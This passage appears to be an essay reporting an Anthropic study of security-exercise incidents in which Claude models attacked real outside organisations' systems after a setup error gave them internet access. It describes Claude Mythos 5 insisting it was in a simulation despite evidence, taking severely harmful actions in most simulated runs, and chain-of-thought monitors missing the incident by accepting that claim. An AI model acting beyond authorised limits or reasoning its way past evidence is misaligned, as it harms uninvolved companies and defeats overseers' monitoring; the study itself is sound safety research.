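In September 2026 Anthropic published a study of more serious incidents, in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access. This study is more informative about inference and guidance because the researchers reran the model from points in the record after changing the evidence it saw.

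Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. So the model had largely failed to work out what the people in charge permitted.

Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made it mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, so a lack of information about the world was mostly not the problem. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

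A further test complicates this division. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less well in the middle of a task that the correct interpretation would have ended. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no single cause for it in the training. Newer models do it less. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

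Claude models plainly have some ability to model intent, so none of these cases is the exact reverse of a predictor without goals, which would be a capable agent with no such ability. The cases are closer to Bensinger's genie, which knows what people mean but acts on something else, except that here the models acted on the task people had assigned. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond that task in the four security incidents. The models pursued what the instructions asked for and gave too little weight to the limits that any reasonable person would have assumed.

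The biased reasoning also gives developers a practical reason to keep a model of people's wishes outside the agent that consults it. If the same system both pursues a task and judges whether people would object, the task can distort the judgement. But separating the two is only part of a solution. Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' written reasoning, and these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the claim in that reasoning that the environment was a simulation and no real harm was taking place. A monitor shown the same outputs as the fresh copies, without Mythos 5's account of them, might have reached a different conclusion.
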